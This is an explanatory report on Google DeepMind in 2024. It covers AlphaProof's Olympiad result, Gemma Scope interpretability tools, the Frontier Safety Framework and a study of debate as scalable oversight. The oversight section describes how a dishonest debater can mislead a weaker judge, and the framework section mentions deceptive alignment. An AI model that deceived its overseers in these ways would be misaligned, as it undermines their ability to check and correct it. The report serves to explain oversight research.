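# Google DeepMind, July to September 2024: the Mathematical Olympiad result, Gemma Scope and the staff letter on military contracts

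## Google DeepMind in the summer of 2024

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence research division. It builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products, and does research in mathematics, biology and AI safety. On 25 July 2024 it announced that two of its systems had matched the score of a silver medallist at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Six days later it released a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, and Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside the Gemma 2 models. On 22 August TIME magazine reported that nearly 200 employees had signed a letter asking the company to drop its contracts with military organisations.

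### From London start-up to Google's model builder

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and ran it from the start. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), he recalled that many people at the time considered general AI science fiction. Google bought the company in January 2014 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at $400 million to $500 million, according to the AFP news agency's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The founders obtained a promise about military use as part of the sale, and for years afterwards the laboratory operated with some independence from Google's headquarters in California.

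DeepMind's managers wanted that distance in writing, and their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, called off the talks in late April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) retold the Wall Street Journal's account and added that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

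Two years later, Google moved in the opposite direction. On 20 April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the AI team inside Google Research, and made Hassabis chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave a similar official explanation in *Google DeepMind* (2023). They wrote that pooling the two teams would speed up progress and that the new unit's research would help power Google's next products.

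In April 2024 Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that all the teams that built large models would move into Google DeepMind, and that Google's product divisions would get their models from it. The Responsible AI teams from Google Research moved too, to be closer to the people training the models. By July 2024 the division was both a research laboratory of roughly 4,000 people (TIME put the letter's signatures at about 5% of headcount) and the supplier of models to the rest of Google, including Google Cloud, which rents computing and AI services to outside customers. The staff letter grew out of the division's role as a supplier. On 17 October 2024, just after the quarter, Pichai announced in *The AI opportunity* (2024) that the team behind the Gemini app would join as well, which gave the laboratory a consumer product to run.

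Hassabis led the division until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over. Dean left at the same time to found a company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune that the change continued a gradual shift of power from London to California (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this, saying that London remains central and DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

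### Gemini and Gemma

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. Google trains and runs its models largely on TPUs (tensor processing units), chips it designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download the parameters and run the model on their own machines, under a licence.

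Google keeps the parameters of its Gemini models private, and people use the models through its products or a paid interface for software developers. Gemma is its family of small, open-weight models. Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024 in versions with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, and *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced the 2-billion-parameter version on 31 July.

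Outside scientists can examine the internal workings of a Gemma model, which nobody outside Google can do with Gemini. But Google can't take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

### The safety teams and the Frontier Safety Framework

Anca Dragan led the division's AI Safety and Alignment organisation. One part of it, Gemini Safety, did the safety training for the current Gemini models. Another worked on aligning models with a plurality of values and viewpoints. The AGI Safety & Alignment team focused on catastrophic risks from AI (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led that team, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August.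 One author of the team's August post told a reader that the team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. That is about 1% of Google DeepMind, not including people who worked on the safety of current products.

On 17 May 2024 the company published its Frontier Safety Framework, a plan for noticing dangerous abilities in future models before those abilities arrive. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, placed the risks beyond the reach of the models of the day and hoped to have the plan fully working by early 2025. It rests on thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels. There were seven, in four areas:

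- **Autonomy:** a model that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.
- **Biosecurity:** a model that gives a non-expert significant help in developing a known biological threat, or gives an expert significant help in developing a new one.
- **Cybersecurity:** a model that fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, or one that enables an amateur to carry out a severe attack, for instance on critical infrastructure.
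- **Machine learning research:** a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory, or one that could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

The company would test its models for signs that they were nearing a threshold. It aimed to do so each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If the tests found such signs, staff would write a response plan, using five levels of protection against theft of the weights and four levels of restriction on how people could use the model.

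Very little of this bound the company. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the document uses the word "aim" throughout but never "commit". He also objected that it did not tie specific thresholds to specific levels of protection, so a reader could not tell what Google would do if a model crossed one. The nearest thing to a promise concerns a model that triggers a warning before the protections are ready. In that case, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This wording allows the company to add protocols instead of pausing.

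Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), of the safety team, called the criticism accurate in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of recent work that they posted on the Alignment Forum on 20 August. They replied that the science was young, that best practice would change, and that what mattered was whether the work got done. They had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, published the results, and considered them sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They had also run such tests on Gemma 2. One commenter called the framework "a baseline of zero", since it amounted to a promise of some unspecified action. The team's answer is reasonable for the models of 2024, which by its own tests were not close to extreme risk, but it does not help with the case the framework was for, a model that does reach a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) published a second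 version of the framework on 4 February 2025, which added deceptive alignment, the danger of a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

Most of the August post concerned research. Shah and colleagues named three large bets of the previous eighteen months: the capability testing just described, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings, to which Gemma Scope belongs), and what they call amplified oversight. The team had also studied why some networks suddenly start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, hoping that understanding training better would make models safer. This had mostly not worked, and they had stopped investing in the area. They also warned that the three bets were not a systematic plan. Even perfect oversight during training would not settle how a model behaves in situations unlike those it trained on, and they were rewriting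 their overall approach to account for this.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, but those judgements stop being reliable once the model knows more than the judge. Amplified oversight, which most researchers call scalable oversight, tries to address this problem. In debate, one proposed method, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws.

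In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time can settle problems far harder than any it could solve alone. But real models don't play perfectly, and a dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-questions so hard that its honest opponent can't answer them either. Researchers at the company had devised a version of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. According to the August post, this version still required too much work from the honest side.

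In July, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate in practice, with language models in every role, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions with images, and reduced each question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In debate, two debaters argued for three rounds. In consultancy, the alternative, a single model argued for one answer and the judge asked it questions. The judges also answered every question without help, as a baseline.

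Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues themselves say. They made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply believed it would do no better than chance.

On reading tasks, where only the debaters could see the article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than unaided. Yet all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. The text questions where debaters and judge had the same information are closest to the real problem, in which the human can see everything and still can't follow it. On these, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than without (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

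Debate looked more useful when the arguing model could choose its side. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. A consultant arguing without an opponent persuaded the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also doubted some of the right ones. This is probably better for training, since accepting wrong answers would teach the model to keep giving them.

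These results all came from prompting finished models. Debate's proponents intend the debaters to be trained to win, but these had not been, and no human acted as a judge. In their August post, Shah and colleagues read the results more soberly than the paper's abstract might suggest. They said that when judges and debaters had the same information, weak judges did not perform better with a debate than without one. Because the arguments seemed good, they suspected that the judges were the problem and planned to train better judges before training debaters.

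A commenter called bhauth doubted that this would be enough, and gave the example of an inventor who shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity for ever. You know the box is a fraud, but your boss has no concept of energy, so your best argument means nothing to them. Shah replied that an honest debater can split the argument into smaller claims and pursue only the one the other side disputes, until the debate reaches something the judge can check. Bhauth asked what happens if the judge can't grasp the concepts even then. Shah did not expect the gap between judge and debaters to be that large, and wanted to keep it small by having each generation of AI help oversee the next. Neither persuaded the other, and the 2024 experiments could not settle the disagreement, because none of the debaters was far beyond human ability.

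The question is still a practical one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

### Calendar of the quarter

In August 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He had left Google and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google also hired some of his colleagues and licensed the company's technology. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini and stayed until June 2026, when, Fortune reported, he left for OpenAI.

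| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Kenton and colleagues publish the debate study. |
| 25 July | Google DeepMind announces its Mathematical Olympiad result. |
| 31 July | Google releases Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope and ShieldGemma, a set of filters for harmful text. |
| August | Google hires Shazeer and others from Character.AI. |
| 20 August | The AGI safety team posts its summary of recent work. |
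| 22 August | TIME reports the staff letter on military contracts. |
| September | Google DeepMind presents AlphaProteo, a system that designs new proteins to bind to chosen target molecules. |
| September | Google releases updated versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. |
| September | Google DeepMind gives the name AlphaChip to its method for arranging the components of a computer chip, which Google has used in designing its TPUs. |

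## July: silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of the gold-medal line, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

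### Lean and its tactics

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians use Lean because a tiny error can invalidate a long proof, and checking by hand is slow and unreliable. The user first translates the theorem into Lean, which is called formalisation, and then builds the proof with tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved.

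If you know that P and Q are both true and want to prove "Q and P", one tactic splits the goal into Q and P, and another proves each from what you already know. Lean displays the known facts and open goals after every step. The tactics also build a complete record of the argument, which Lean's core program, the kernel, checks. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies definitions and theorems that people have already formalised.

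This makes Lean useful for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. A language model can write a proof in English with a plausible but false step, and a grader who misses the step rewards the mistake. The judges in the debate experiments had a similar weakness. Lean's kernel rejects a false step however plausible it looks, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

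### How AlphaProof works

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the method behind AlphaProof. The system is modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof's central component is a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It takes the current state of a proof as input, proposes tactics to try next, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

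The search then builds a tree in which each node is a state of the proof and each branch a tactic. At a state *s*, it follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Here *Q* is higher the closer the tactic seems to bring the proof to its end. It equals γ raised to the power *n* − 1, where *n* is the estimated number of tactics left and γ is a discount factor. If γ were 0.9, *Q* would be 0.66 for a proof five tactics from its end and 0.39 for one ten tactics away. π is the probability the network gives to the tactic, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and the factors *c* and τ adjust how widely the search explores. The second term is large for a tactic that has a high probability but has rarely been tried, so the search keeps testing alternatives to the tactic that currently looks best.

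When the search reaches a new state, the network generates several tactics, Lean runs them, and the search drops any that fail. AlphaProof can keep one tree for the whole attempt and return to any part of it, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into two parts, the value after the split depends only on the longer part. If one part needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 5, the value is −5 after the split and −6 before it, because the splitting tactic also counts. Parts needing 4 and 4 would score −4, and parts needing 1 and 7 would score −7, although the total is eight in each case. The rule therefore encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. At a split, the search also favours the part that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

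Under the rule, a proof earns no credit for being easy to follow. On the day of the announcement, Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, shared the news on the Lean community's online forum on behalf of the AlphaProof team. Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, read the proofs there and called them "incredibly ugly". The proof for Problem 2 is valid, but it opens with an induction on the number 12 in which the base case contains all the substantive reasoning and the remaining step is trivial.

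### Eighty million practice problems

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 examples of single proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. For reinforcement learning it needed far more problems than anyone had formalised. Hubert and colleagues had a version of Gemini translate each of about 1 million problems into Lean several times, in different ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements.

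Many translations were wrong. Before the contest, the translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on a single try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems in the sample. Mistranslated problems could still be used for training, because each was a precise statement that was either provable or not. The system randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement. It gave priority to new problems and to those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed more search after failures. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

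This main phase took about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days. Producing the translations took another 100,000 TPU days. Hubert and colleagues concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

### Training on one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on that one problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous statements. The most promising variants are used to generate more, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the original together. Because Lean checks every attempt, the copy can learn without being given a solution to the original.

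The table gives the share of problems solved on two test sets. One has 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and the other has 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
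| Test-time reinforcement learning, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra training clearly helps, though unevenly, and it takes a lot of computation. With it, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the past IMO problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. The text the network first learned from may have included ordinary-language solutions to some old IMO problems, though the team excluded Lean proofs of the test problems. The 2024 contest problems were new, so this concern doesn't apply to them.

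### AlphaGeometry 2

Mathlib lacked much of the geometry that Olympiad problems use, so Google DeepMind gave those problems to a separate system with its own formal language. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe its two parts. A symbolic engine applies a fixed set of rules to a diagram until it can deduce nothing new. If it hasn't reached the goal, a language model proposes a point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again.

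Problem 4 in 2024 asked for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle with two of the triangle's corners. This created several pairs of similar triangles, from which the engine could deduce the result. Once the problem was in formal language, AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds.

The language model learned from around 300 million theorems that the engine had generated from random diagrams, with no human-written problems among them. The team split the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, or 84%. Its predecessor solved 54%, and an average gold medallist would have solved about 41 problems. The new engine alone solved 16.

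The other 26 may not have needed a language model. In December 2025, Duan, Liang and colleagues reported in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that adding points at random, with a fast engine of their own, solved 25 of 30 problems in a standard benchmark. The first AlphaGeometry also had a reported score of 25, but Duan and colleagues found an error in one of its proofs. When they replaced chance with simple rules, such as trying a point where three lines meet, they solved 28. The same rules solved the 2024 Olympiad problem within 20 seconds on ordinary processors, with no neural network.

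AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 problems in the benchmark, more than the method of adding random points did. The benchmark is also fairly easy. On the 65 hardest problems of a larger set, the random-point method and the first AlphaGeometry solved two each. Still, Problem 4 is poor evidence that the language model was necessary.

### The 2024 test

The team stopped AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings before the organisers released the problems. Lean experts then formalised the five non-geometry problems by hand. They could not formalise Problem 5, in combinatorics, on the first day.

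Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for instance, asked for all real numbers with a certain property, and the answer is the even integers. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, produced 500 candidate answers per problem. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong ones for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. It then attempted full proofs of the promising candidates that remained.

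Each of its three solutions took two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning. One was for Problem 6, the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the contest's rules and gave each full points. In Google DeepMind's announcement, Gowers described one of the program's constructions as well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

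Objections came within minutes. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, asked on the Lean forum whether three days' work could earn a silver medal when students get two sessions of four and a half hours. He pointed out that students would solve far more in three days, but congratulated the team on beating every earlier system by a wide margin. Wieser joked that a medallist probably also has to be human and under 20. Hubert and colleagues accept that the time far exceeded the limit, but reply that even the most advanced earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems. That is a fair defence of the research, but the system is still comparable to a medallist only in its score.

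The human translation is a fairly minor limitation. The judges had told the team beforehand that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, and contestants also receive the problems in their own languages. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof solved. The trouble with Problem 5 is more serious, because the system can't start on a problem that nobody has managed to state in Lean.

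Heather Macbeth, another Lean user, asked whether people had supplied the answers to the problems that required one. Buzzard confirmed that they had not, adding, "Otherwise I would have been ripping the claim to shreds". Wieser said that the formal statement was an equation with a blank for the answer, and that safeguards stopped AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the equation's type, the kind of mathematical object it compares. The 2025 paper showed that the winning answers were Gemini's guesses, so three systems together earned the silver-medal score.

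### Would it help with research?

Someone on the forum asked whether AlphaProof could already attempt research mathematics. Buzzard said no, and called the IMO "child's play" in comparison. He said its problems can all be solved with a short list of techniques, whereas a research advance can take months or years, and that Lean did not yet have the definitions needed even to state the interesting conjectures in his own field. Gowers was much more hopeful in that day's New York Times, and thought it a fairly safe bet that a useful research tool wasn't far off.

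Kim Morrison, who also works on Lean, suggested a modest use that didn't depend on either view. A mathematician working on a large problem often thinks of a smaller statement that would help if it were true. A system that sometimes confirmed such statements would save a lot of time, even if its proofs were unreadable. Luigi Massacci, a Lean expert who had advised the project, cautioned that few mathematicians have access to computers like Google's.

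Buzzard admitted that he was hard to satisfy. If a machine proved a known theorem, he could say that it had seen the proof, and if it solved a new Olympiad problem, he could say that it had seen the techniques. The alternative was a contest to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which could already be stated in Mathlib, but "everyone knows this is ridiculous". Will Sawin, another mathematician on the forum, proposed a middle option, a public list of 573 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Many were simple to state, and people solved a few every so often.

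### Gold in 2025 and the proofs of 2026

At the July 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer and explores several approaches in parallel. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It worked in ordinary language throughout and within the contest's time limit, and the IMO's own graders marked its solutions. The company had tested an early system of this kind alongside AlphaProof in 2024. The objections about time and translation did not apply to the 2025 result, which also showed that a system could reach gold without Lean.

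The research tools that Gowers expected had begun to arrive before that contest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems from several fields. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. In May 2026, a group that included Hubert, Wieser and other members of the AlphaProof team took up Erdős's problems. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), they built an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step, and it solved nine open problems.

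The year's most famous proofs came from other companies. In September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that three researchers soon showed that the two did not correspond. The Lean check therefore could not confirm that the written proof was correct.

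A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, gives the tightest possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof working with Claude, the company's AI model. An earlier attempt by Claude had failed but produced a smaller new result, which Anthropic published. The full proof took months of repeated work under Alpöge's expert guidance, according to Quanta, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt. AlphaProof was not used in any of this work.

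Alpöge published no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than people have ever written in the language. The theorem it proves is the Mathlib statement that Buzzard had mentioned in 2024, and the community tested it against four criteria that Buzzard had set out just eight days before the release. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they reported a day later that the proof met them all:

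- Mathlib's formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

After seeing AlphaProof's solutions in 2024, Morrison worried whether human and AI mathematicians would be able to understand each other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from Alpöge's proof will take years. Alpöge's own attempts to write it out in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages.

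## 31 July and August: Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope

Gemma 2 2B, the small model that Google released on 31 July 2024, has 2.6 billion parameters despite its name, according to Hugging Face's *Google releases Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope*, and runs on an ordinary laptop. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models.)

Google trained Gemma 2 2B by distillation. In ordinary training, a language model learns to raise the probability of the one token that came next in a text. In distillation, a larger model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the small model learns to match those probabilities. If a text says "She poured the tea into the cup", ordinary training uses only "cup" as the target for the last word. The larger model might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 20% and "carpet" almost nothing, so the small model learns more from the same sentence.

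Nanda and colleagues advertised that Gemma 2 2B had overtaken every version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score, which for Gemma 2 2B had a margin of error of 10 points either way. The score measures which answers people prefer, and they can prefer a fluent answer that contains a mistake.

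Gemma's results on fixed tests were more mixed. Hugging Face compared the chat version with other small models, though not with GPT-3.5. Gemma averaged 17.0 over six tests, against 15.5 for Microsoft's Phi-2. Gemma led because it scored 56.7 on a test of following instructions, where Phi-2 scored 27.4. Phi-2 had the higher average on the other five tests, and Gemma scored 0.1 on hard mathematics.

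Google also released ShieldGemma that day, a set of three classifiers that check the text going into or out of a chatbot for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A developer gives the model a written rule and asks whether the text breaks it, and the probability the model assigns to "Yes" is the score. The 2B, 9B and 27B versions performed almost the same on Google's own test prompts, scoring 0.825, 0.828 and 0.830 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. GPT-4 scored 0.810.

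### Why activations are hard to read

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, the list that passes from one layer to the next has 2,304 numbers per token. A neuron, the network's smallest unit, is usually active for many unrelated concepts, although researchers once hoped that each would stand for only one.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern across many numbers, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as the model uses few concepts at a time. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the example of a model that uses the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for a text about omelettes, but seldom uses both together.

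A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation **x** into a list of strengths **f**, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol\theta}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

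The matrices *W* and the vectors **b** are the numbers that training adjusts. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction, called a latent, and the matching entry in **f** is its strength. There are far more latents than numbers in the activation: Gemma Scope's SAEs have between about 16,000 and 1 million each. JumpReLU sets most of the strengths to zero:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

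Each latent has its own threshold θ, also learned in training. Suppose three latents have inputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, and thresholds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01. The outputs are 0.9, 0 and 0.05, so two latents are active. A plain ReLU, the older rule, sets only negative inputs to zero, so it would keep all three.

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_0$$

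The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is λ times the number of active latents. In the example the penalty is 2λ instead of 3λ, so leaving out the second latent lowers the total loss if the squared error rises by less than λ. Early SAEs instead penalised the sum of the strengths, which also reduced the strengths of latents that should have been active, whereas JumpReLU does not change strengths above the threshold.

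Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, and its latents come without names. To find out what a latent stands for, they collect the texts in which it is active. One of Gemma Scope's latents is active on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so it apparently marks idioms. Anyone can look up latents like this in a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia.

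### What Google released

The technical paper, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), followed in August. The team trained SAEs at three points in every layer of the 2B and 9B models: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total passed to the next layer. They also covered a few layers of the 27B model. Nearly all the SAEs were trained on the base models, the versions not yet trained as chatbots.

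The main set has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many probably overlap. Counting versions with different numbers of active latents, there are more than 2,000. Training them took over 20% of the computation used for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. The team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia. Few university groups could have paid for this. Earlier work on large models had mostly covered a single layer, often of a private model that outsiders could not study.

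Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs by replacing the model's real activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Errors in the residual stream worsened predictions most, since every later layer depends on it. The SAEs performed worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

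Human raters found the latents of JumpReLU SAEs about as easy to interpret as those of two other types, so JumpReLU's advantage is accuracy. The team also tried the base model's SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs raised the chat model's prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on it directly, so researchers can use them to study chat models. But an SAE can preserve a model's predictions without its latents matching any real concept, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to measure SAE quality.

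### Latents for known and unknown names

An early success came in November 2024, from a group that included two members of the DeepMind team. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched Gemma Scope for latents that were active on one set of names but not the other.

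They found some latents that worked for all four kinds of name, mostly in the middle layers. One is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents affect the model's behavior by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model is running. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which normally refused only some of them. With the "unknown" direction added, it refused nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer use the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9B model.

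The latents came from SAEs of the base model, before Google had trained it to respond that it doesn't know an answer. Chat training therefore seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use. This finding is useful for understanding hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. However, Ferrando and colleagues needed a labelled list of names to find the latents, and anyone with labels can also use a tool that takes much less compute.

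### The contest with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for the one direction in the activations that best separates two sets of labelled examples. It doesn't require an SAE and uses fewer resources. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with probes and other simple methods under difficult conditions: little data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods brought no consistent improvement.

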